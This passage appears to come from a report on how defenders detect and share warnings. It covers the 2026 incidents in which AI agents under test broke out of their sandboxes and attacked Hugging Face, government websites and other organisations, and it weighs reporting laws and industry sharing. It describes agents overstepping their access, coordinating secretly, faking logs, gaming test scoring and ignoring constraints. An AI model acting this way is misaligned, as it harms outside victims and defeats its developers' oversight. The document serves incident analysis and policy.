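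Defences that rely on machine learning have no such test. An attacker may try to teach the model to treat a malicious file as safe or a popular program as dangerous. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018), a conference presentation by Microsoft staff, covered how to protect the company's models from attackers. The problem could grow as companies give more of the work to AI agents that remember past events and decide what to investigate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists "memory poisoning" among the risks. An agent that stored an attacker's false claim as a fact might act on it weeks later, and other agents might copy the mistake.

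When an alert can't include proof that it is correct, the network can wait for several members to report the same thing. In the first chapter's starting case, the third report comes around the 150th strike, 100 strikes after the first report. Waiting for it allows about 40 more break-ins among 10,000 defenders, a modest number in exchange for not having to rely on a single member's word. If only one victim in 5,000 reports the attack, the third report would probably never come.

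Waiting for three reports doesn't help if one attacker can join the network under three names. In Vigilante, an attacker with thousands of false identities could also surround honest machines and keep alerts from reaching them. Costa and colleagues therefore required every machine to hold a certificate from a trusted authority before it could join. Members have to trust that authority, even though they don't have to trust one another's alerts.

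## The 2026 rogue-agent incidents: who noticed, who was told, and when

A system like Vigilante can warn a whole network within seconds, but only after some machine has recognised the attack. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and using websites) attacked real organisations without anyone's permission, and some of the victims did not find out for months. Most of the attacks were accidents that happened while AI developers were training or testing models, so they became an unplanned trial of how well defenders notice an AI attacker and warn one another.

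### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of servers and copied four private code repositories.

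The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including preparations on the preceding Thursday and Friday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts detected the break-in by connecting several signals. The post appeared on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, about 94% of the recorded actions had already happened by then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*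 (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one machine to administrator control.

Hugging Face stopped the attack, but its actions may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' activity wound down after many of their test runs ended on 12 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not establish why those runs ended when they did.

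Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for trusted defenders.

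### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had reason to worry about its agents long before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, responders found that the agents had taken it over. OpenAI shut the server down, reported the flaw to JFrog, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

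Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Different people in the company knew different parts of what was happening. According to OpenAI's report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

A cyber test is also supposed to produce attacks. An alarm about a program probing the network would be urgent in an ordinary office, but OpenAI's responders had an innocent explanation for it. They were right that the activity came from a test, but they misjudged how far the agents would go.

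Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but did not say whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in a third party's online account, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke the credentials.

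Hugging Face and OpenAI had been investigating the same agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also come across the same online account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the less flattering account in the August report, the alarm of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI therefore discovered its role a week after the break-in had ended, while investigating a different attack.

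The companies made the connection less than a day after they compared their evidence. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have made the connection three days earlier. It might then have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they took control of another cluster inside OpenAI.

### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

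The agents shared information much faster than the defenders did. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and they had already sent over 1,000 messages. On 10 July one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials for the others to use. OpenAI and Hugging Face first compared stolen credentials ten days later.

OpenAI said in July that the agents were seeking the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Defenders can use an attacker's motive to guess its next target, so a mistaken first account could lead them to warn the wrong people.

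METR's independent report does not verify OpenAI's account of who noticed what, because OpenAI's investigation was outside its scope. The report also did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes otherwise. METR adds that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. Hugging Face can confirm its own contacts with OpenAI, but the account of the missed alarms in May, June and early July comes only from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent it.

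### The traces that reached other defenders

Hugging Face extracted indicators from the attack logs but listed none of them in its post of 16 July. In the post, the company explained how the intruder had got in, advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, and said it had informed law enforcement. A commenter asked whether there was a feed that would notify people of future incidents.

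Hugging Face followed with a long technical timeline on 27 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's reason for publishing it: "the technique matters more than the incident." The Pyramid of Pain supports that choice. The agents kept moving between ordinary public web services, and the security company Elastic notes that such shifting infrastructure rarely leaves a domain worth blocking for long. Blocking the services would also have cut off many innocent users.

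Elastic matched each stage of the published attack to detection rules it already offered, then replayed the attack with mock data. This helps customers choose which rules to switch on, but it doesn't show that the rules would have caught the real agents, and Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage. Elastic also passed on signs of an AI attacker that Hugging Face's responders had noticed, such as repeating an action that had already succeeded or following a skilful attack with a malformed command. It recommends these as clues for an analyst because they are too unreliable to justify automatic blocking.

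ThaiCERT, Thailand's national incident-response team, relayed the first disclosure on 21 July in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center urged defenders to use short-lived credentials and not to assume that their analysis tools will accept real attack data. Neither publication contained much that software could match against a log.

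Reporting the software flaws probably protected more people than the other disclosures did. By 28 July, JFrog's release notes listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI's staff, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Any organisation that runs Artifactory can fix those flaws by installing the update, even if it doesn't know about the incident involving Hugging Face.

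OpenAI blocked one Artifactory flaw on 5 and 6 July, but within two days of the tests restarting, the agents had found another way out through the same product. Sharing a patch helps other defenders much less against an attacker that can quickly find the next flaw than against one that depends on a single flaw.

The agents had also entered four accounts on four other online services. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had promised to notify the services' owners but had not named them publicly. On the same day, Hugging Face corrected its description of the incident to make clear that the agents had used a program left open to the internet by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and had not broken into Modal itself.

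OpenAI seems to be the only organisation that found an intruder by comparing its records with Hugging Face's traces, and that intruder was OpenAI's own agent.

### How long other victims waited

Hugging Face's disclosure was unusually quick. Most of the dates in the table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The last column shows the number of days from the act to the first public disclosure, and a dash marks a date missing from the cited accounts.

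| Target (developer) | Act | Developer knew | Victim told | First public disclosure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed by itself | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | 98 |
| Library and Archives Canada (possibly OpenAI) | 28 May, 9 June | – | 28 September, by Transluce | 28 September, by Transluce | 123, 111 |
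| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | 110–140 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | – | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | – |
| Another organisation (Anthropic) | January | August | – | September, by Anthropic | Over 210 |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | – | – | 9 October, by Anthropic | 83 |

The Australian portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public two weeks later, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long. The damage was small, but Australia could not check that during those 84 days because it didn't know about the intrusion.

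In the first chapter's model, an attacker that struck one organisation an hour would hit 2,016 in 84 days. At the model's starting rate of 100 an hour, even Hugging Face's disclosure would have come too late.

Much of the delay can occur before anyone knows there is an incident to report. Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident, then disclosed it within weeks. A faster warning channel would have saved little of that time.

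The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was quicker. It noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and had published its findings by 5 August, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had allowed the models internet access but was not monitoring the tests in real time. The data transfers that exposed the agents are a sign that defenders also look for with human intruders.

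### Whether one disclosure led to others

OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review its agents' activity more broadly (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). On 25 September it announced that the review had found unexpected visits by the agents to several US government websites, but no sign that they had broken into them.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs before disclosing its first three incidents, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company.

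Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models for security risks, ran Meta's test. Its spokesperson said the Meta case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also ran the May tests in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. A supplier that serves several AI developers is well placed to warn them all, as Okta was with its customers. However, Google did not disclose its case until The Wall Street Journal asked about it, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Google may have known for some time, so its silence does not show that it had failed to look for such incidents.

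To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant records, and the agents missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records to share with METR. They included the January incident, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside machine, found a password that gave it administrator access, and stopped only when it used up its computing allowance.

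Anthropic was still right not to wait until the search was complete. Three organisations learned about their break-ins in July, and a slower search might have delayed that until September. But a company that announces the results of a quick search should keep looking, and Anthropic had a reason to do so because it was preparing the records for an outsider.

### What outsiders noticed

The cases in the table and Meta's involve twelve targets. According to these accounts, only Hugging Face noticed and reported an attack itself. That would be a report rate of about 8%, but the figure is very rough because other victims may have noticed an attack and not reported it, and some had little to notice. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

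Outside investigators found some incidents that victims and developers had missed. Transluce, a research lab, reported on 25 September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later, it told the Canadian government about the failed attempts to hack the national archives' website in May and June. Canada found no sign that the agents had got in.

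ITPro reported that Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, had found ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another. The sites included a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of technology workers in Poland. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking, and OpenAI said it was prioritizing more serious cases. But for a defender elsewhere, strange messages between agents could be an early sign of something worse. Agents at OpenAI had been using an internal message board for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

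Outsiders can search only what agents leave in public or what a website's owner shows them. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has records of its agents' actions but may not know which of the millions to check. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. On 20 July, for example, a server name and a few credentials were enough to answer within hours a question that neither company had been able to answer alone.

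METR has asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### A vendor's count of the delays

Manifold Security, a company that secures AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action its operator had not intended. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

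The ledger cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed, so the true median is probably higher. For example, if two agents misbehaved on 1 September 2026 and their operators disclosed this after 20 and 120 days, only the first incident would be in the ledger at the end of October. But the 70-day median measures time until public disclosure, and a victim may hear privately before then, as Australia did. The ledger also mixes very different events, from agents leaving a test environment to attacks on widely used software, so its median is a poor guide to how long a serious break-in would stay secret.

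The disclosures also lacked detail. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. Someone who runs the same model would want to know both. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested that CVE records could be a template for what a disclosure should contain. OpenAI says that AI developers do not yet have a clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour and that it is working on a framework.

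### How far an accident resembles a campaign

Hugging Face did not know that a test was under way, so its part of the trial was realistic. The agents attacked systems in everyday use and exploited weaknesses that a capable human could also have found. Hugging Face emphasises the number of actions in its technical timeline, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most actions failed, and the few that worked were hard to spot among the failures.

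In other ways the agents were easier to catch than a deliberate attacker would be. They were trying to pass a test, so their searches included terms from it that wouldn't appear in an attack with another aim. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs the agents left on a machine they used as a base. An attacker that expected an investigation might have deleted those logs. OpenAI could also examine its agents' records and switch the models off. If an AI system were running on stolen computers, no developer would have records to compare with a victim's, and nobody could stop it by ending a test.

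The tests may also have made the developers look worse at noticing attacks than they would be otherwise. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what its models could do. It claims that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. An alert about an attack should also stand out more when it comes from a model meant to be answering customers' emails than from one being tested.

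These differences could lengthen or shorten the delays, so the figures in the table are not direct estimates for a deliberate campaign. Victims would probably take longer to notice an AI system that tried to hide from them. A developer might notice sooner if the system were one of its own products, or might never notice if someone had stolen it.

The incidents also provide little evidence about what happens after a warning goes out. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get something they thought it had, and they did not go on to attack thousands of similar firms, so there were few later victims its warning could have saved. The cases give some evidence about the report rate and the delay, but uptake among other defenders remains untested. The only direct evidence on transfer is OpenAI's failed attempt to stop its own agents by blocking a single flaw.

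## How AI developers share incidents, and what the law makes them report

Since March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI developers have had a private channel for warning one another. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the largest developers. California, New York and the European Union also have laws that require developers to report serious incidents to an authority, but neither the channel nor these laws were designed to warn a company in Hugging Face's position.

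### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed the voluntary agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data
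- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including indicators of who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, hack computers or act autonomously

Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to make a toxin. It can share the prompt in confidence with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, and Google, for example, can test its own model on it and train that model to refuse. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, so recipients may not use the prompt to improve their products in other ways. There are only six recipients, but each can protect everyone who uses its models, much as a few internet providers could filter a worm for thousands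 of networks.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how well its information-sharing agreement works. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that these helped them make their models safer. The update doesn't include how many warnings members sent or how long they took to send them. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described how the agreement was implemented and used as unclear.

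In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that such channels should focus on "signal rather than volume". The federal indicator feed, with its millions of bare domain names and addresses, supports his point. But the Forum could publish the median time between a discovery and a warning without revealing anyone's secrets.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covers a developer's own runaway agents. Its "threats" are attacks on AI models, not by them. But an agent that escapes from a test could count as evidence of a capability of concern, so OpenAI could probably have told the other members what it saw in May and June 2026. Nothing public shows whether it did. Hugging Face is not a member and would not have received such a warning. The Forum plans to include other leading AI developers, but most potential victims of a rogue agent are not AI developers.

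### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The table follows these distinctions and adds an example of each from the Hugging Face case.

| | When | Direction | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Among all participants | Learning and prevention | Hugging Face publishes a timeline of the attack |
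| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually from a company to an authority | Oversight | OpenAI notifies the European Commission |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | Hugging Face revokes stolen credentials |

A legal duty to report is a poor substitute for a warning because the report may arrive two weeks after the event, at an office that has no network to defend and perhaps no staff who can act on it. The Forum is not involved in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's copy of the Forum's workshop slides (2026).

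The Forum also wants to keep sharing and reporting legally separate. It fears that companies would tell other developers less about a problem if doing so also obliged them to tell a regulator. That fear is reasonable, but if the two are separate, a company could discuss an incident with five rivals without telling the authorities or the victim.

### Why copying is easier to share than failure

In April 2026, members of the Forum began cooperating against the copying of their models through distillation. Distillation means collecting a large number of answers from a powerful model and training a cheaper one to imitate them. Developers use it legitimately on their own models, but rivals can also do it without permission. Meserole warns that the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, so criminals could use it for hacking.

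The danger he describes is real, but members also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a cheap copy takes customers from all of them. A developer that reports copying is the victim, so it loses little by speaking up. The accounts or network addresses it shares may belong to someone who is also copying its rivals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all written publicly about such copying in February, two months before the cooperation began.

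A developer that reports a break-in by its own agents is admitting that it harmed somebody else. It may face investigations, lawsuits and worried customers, while its rivals learn from the report. The ten banks in an earlier chapter faced the same problem, but a developer has much more to lose by reporting. Sharing the information could still be valuable. Google and Meta, for example, used the same testing company, so an early private warning from one could have led the other to check its own tests.

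Even when companies share information about the copying of their models through distillation, it is unclear what the law allows. Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies may tell one another under competition and export-control law, and singled out distillation as a subject where clearer guidance would help.

### What three laws require

California's law is SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

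- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

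New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four triggers. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could do large-scale harm.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
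| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | – |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
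| What other defenders see | At most an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | At most an anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons |
| Hugging Face incident | Below the threshold, according to officials | Law not yet in force | OpenAI notified the Commission |

The table's California entries on confidentiality come from the law's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The entries on New York's deadlines and office come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes the European duty.

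Both states keep the reports themselves out of public records. California may share a report with lawmakers, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The yearly summaries go to state leaders and leave out sensitive details.

A defender who did see a report might learn little from it. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out the same four items. Neither law requires a developer to list indicators, describe the attack method or name the organisations its model attacked.

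### The Hugging Face incident under each law

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the office as saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody died, and no one has claimed damage anywhere near $1 billion.

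It is less clear whether the deception trigger applied. It is the only trigger that mentions evaluations, and it excludes only those "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exclusion, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter official could have argued that this was deception outside the exclusion, but would still have had to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

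In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that the Commission confirmed this on 23 July but would not discuss the details. Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act, so the companies may have wanted to build a good relationship with a regulator that would soon have power over them.

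Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays press reports that the European Commission's AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents.

A developer can report an incident to the European Commission without anyone else being warned. From May to early July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. The public learned of this from four outside researchers. The Commission confirmed only afterwards that OpenAI had sent it a report, and its spokesman would not say when, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026).

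Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face if they ran from when OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. That was on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day, well within either state's limit. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. If that had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July. If the agents' unauthorised internet access around 26 May had been reportable, even California's deadline would have fallen a month before the attack.

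Somebody would still have had to act on the report. A state official who read in early July that agents had taken over a server at OpenAI could not have predicted that they would attack Hugging Face next. But the official could have asked whether OpenAI should restart the tests two days later, a question OpenAI's staff judged poorly.

### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, starts from the Hugging Face case. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the developers' own announcements, although several places already had reporting laws. He makes seven recommendations:

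1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which records developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

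Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face most directly, because its staff did not learn whose agents had attacked them until 20 July. If victims could reliably identify an agent's operator, they could call the one company able to switch the agent off. Tracing would help much less against an agent that hides its origin or runs on stolen computers.

The recommendation on investigations responds to the limits of METR and Redwood Research's investigation. OpenAI confined it to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has likewise proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

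California may widen its law. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. Their recommendations are due by 16 November and could lead to a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but finds that California must still ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

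OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened too. It has asked the state to require companies to monitor their models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The wording in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* closely fits the Hugging Face attack. But a company could meet a monitoring requirement without telling anyone what it finds.

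### OpenAI's own framework

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing "misalignment", including cases where models act without permission, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. It published six reports alongside the framework, all about behaviour during training or evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes two of them. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In the other, an agent that needed a web citation uploaded files to the internet to create one, without asking the user.

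California law would not have required a report of either event. Publishing them lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models, and anyone can read the reports without belonging to the Forum. Publishing them also makes it harder for OpenAI to treat the next such event as trivial.

OpenAI still decides what to investigate and which results to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he called it a step in the right direction. A company might disclose mildly embarrassing incidents but withhold one that could lead to a lawsuit. An outside investigator could check for this by comparing a sample of OpenAI's records with what the company has published, as METR did for a single incident.

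### Talks on a national standard

The White House's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October 2026. It agreed to develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It did not discuss new laws.

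TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that on 10 October the task force told AI companies to notify federal authorities of rogue agents immediately or face consequences. If so, the companies had no detailed rules for doing this, because the task force was still discussing national reporting standards on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, described progress on standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also considered how companies that run power grids, banks and other essential services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. For now, the 2015 Act gives some of that legal protection.

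In October, three other agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. They include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without confirmed containment. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a later report on a NIST workshop records calls for common reporting formats. With a shared format, software could compare incidents from several developers, as STIX lets it do for indicators.

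A federal standard could also replace some of the state duties. Under its reporting section, California can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least as strict as the state's own, and developers that comply would then not have to report to California. New York can also approve a federal standard, but developers would still have to send its office the same reports at the same time.

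### Objections to a wider duty

Companies fear that what they report will end up in court. The fear has some basis, since California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack became public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes "safe harbor" rules that would protect developers from liability arising from their reports, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Such a rule could go too far if reporting a break-in also cancelled the developer's liability for the break-in itself, because Hugging Face could then not recover its losses from OpenAI. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let the victim sue using its own logs.

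Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since both states already keep reports confidential. But confidentiality makes the reports useless to other defenders and makes it hard to check whether developers are complying with the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A year without published reports could mean that there were no incidents or that developers didn't report them. An authority could ease both problems by keeping the full report secret and sending other defenders a short warning with the attack method and any indicators, as sharing centres do when they remove a victim's name.

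The Forum worries most about definitions so broad that minor reports bury the serious ones. The number of reports would depend almost entirely on what developers must report. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, about one run in twelve included unauthorised actions against outsiders. At that rate, a rule covering all such actions would apply to more than 11,000 of the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic's first review found only three break-ins. The two sets of tests were very different, so the 11,000 figure is only an illustration, but a rule limited to attempted or successful break-ins at other organisations would probably produce a manageable number of reports.

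GovAI and the Forum disagree about what to do with the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum wants companies to share near misses mostly voluntarily, so that they discuss early signs freely. Its six member companies would bear the burden of a mandatory rule, and the record of 2026 is a reason not to rely on their goodwill. Google, for example, disclosed its model's break-ins only when a newspaper asked. If companies had to report only the most serious near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment and reaching the internet, they could still share most small anomalies voluntarily.

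The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. OpenAI had a day to prepare its first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that account turned out to be wrong. But a company can keep its first report brief and say what it doesn't know. California lets developers amend their reports, and under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act companies send a brief early warning before the full report.

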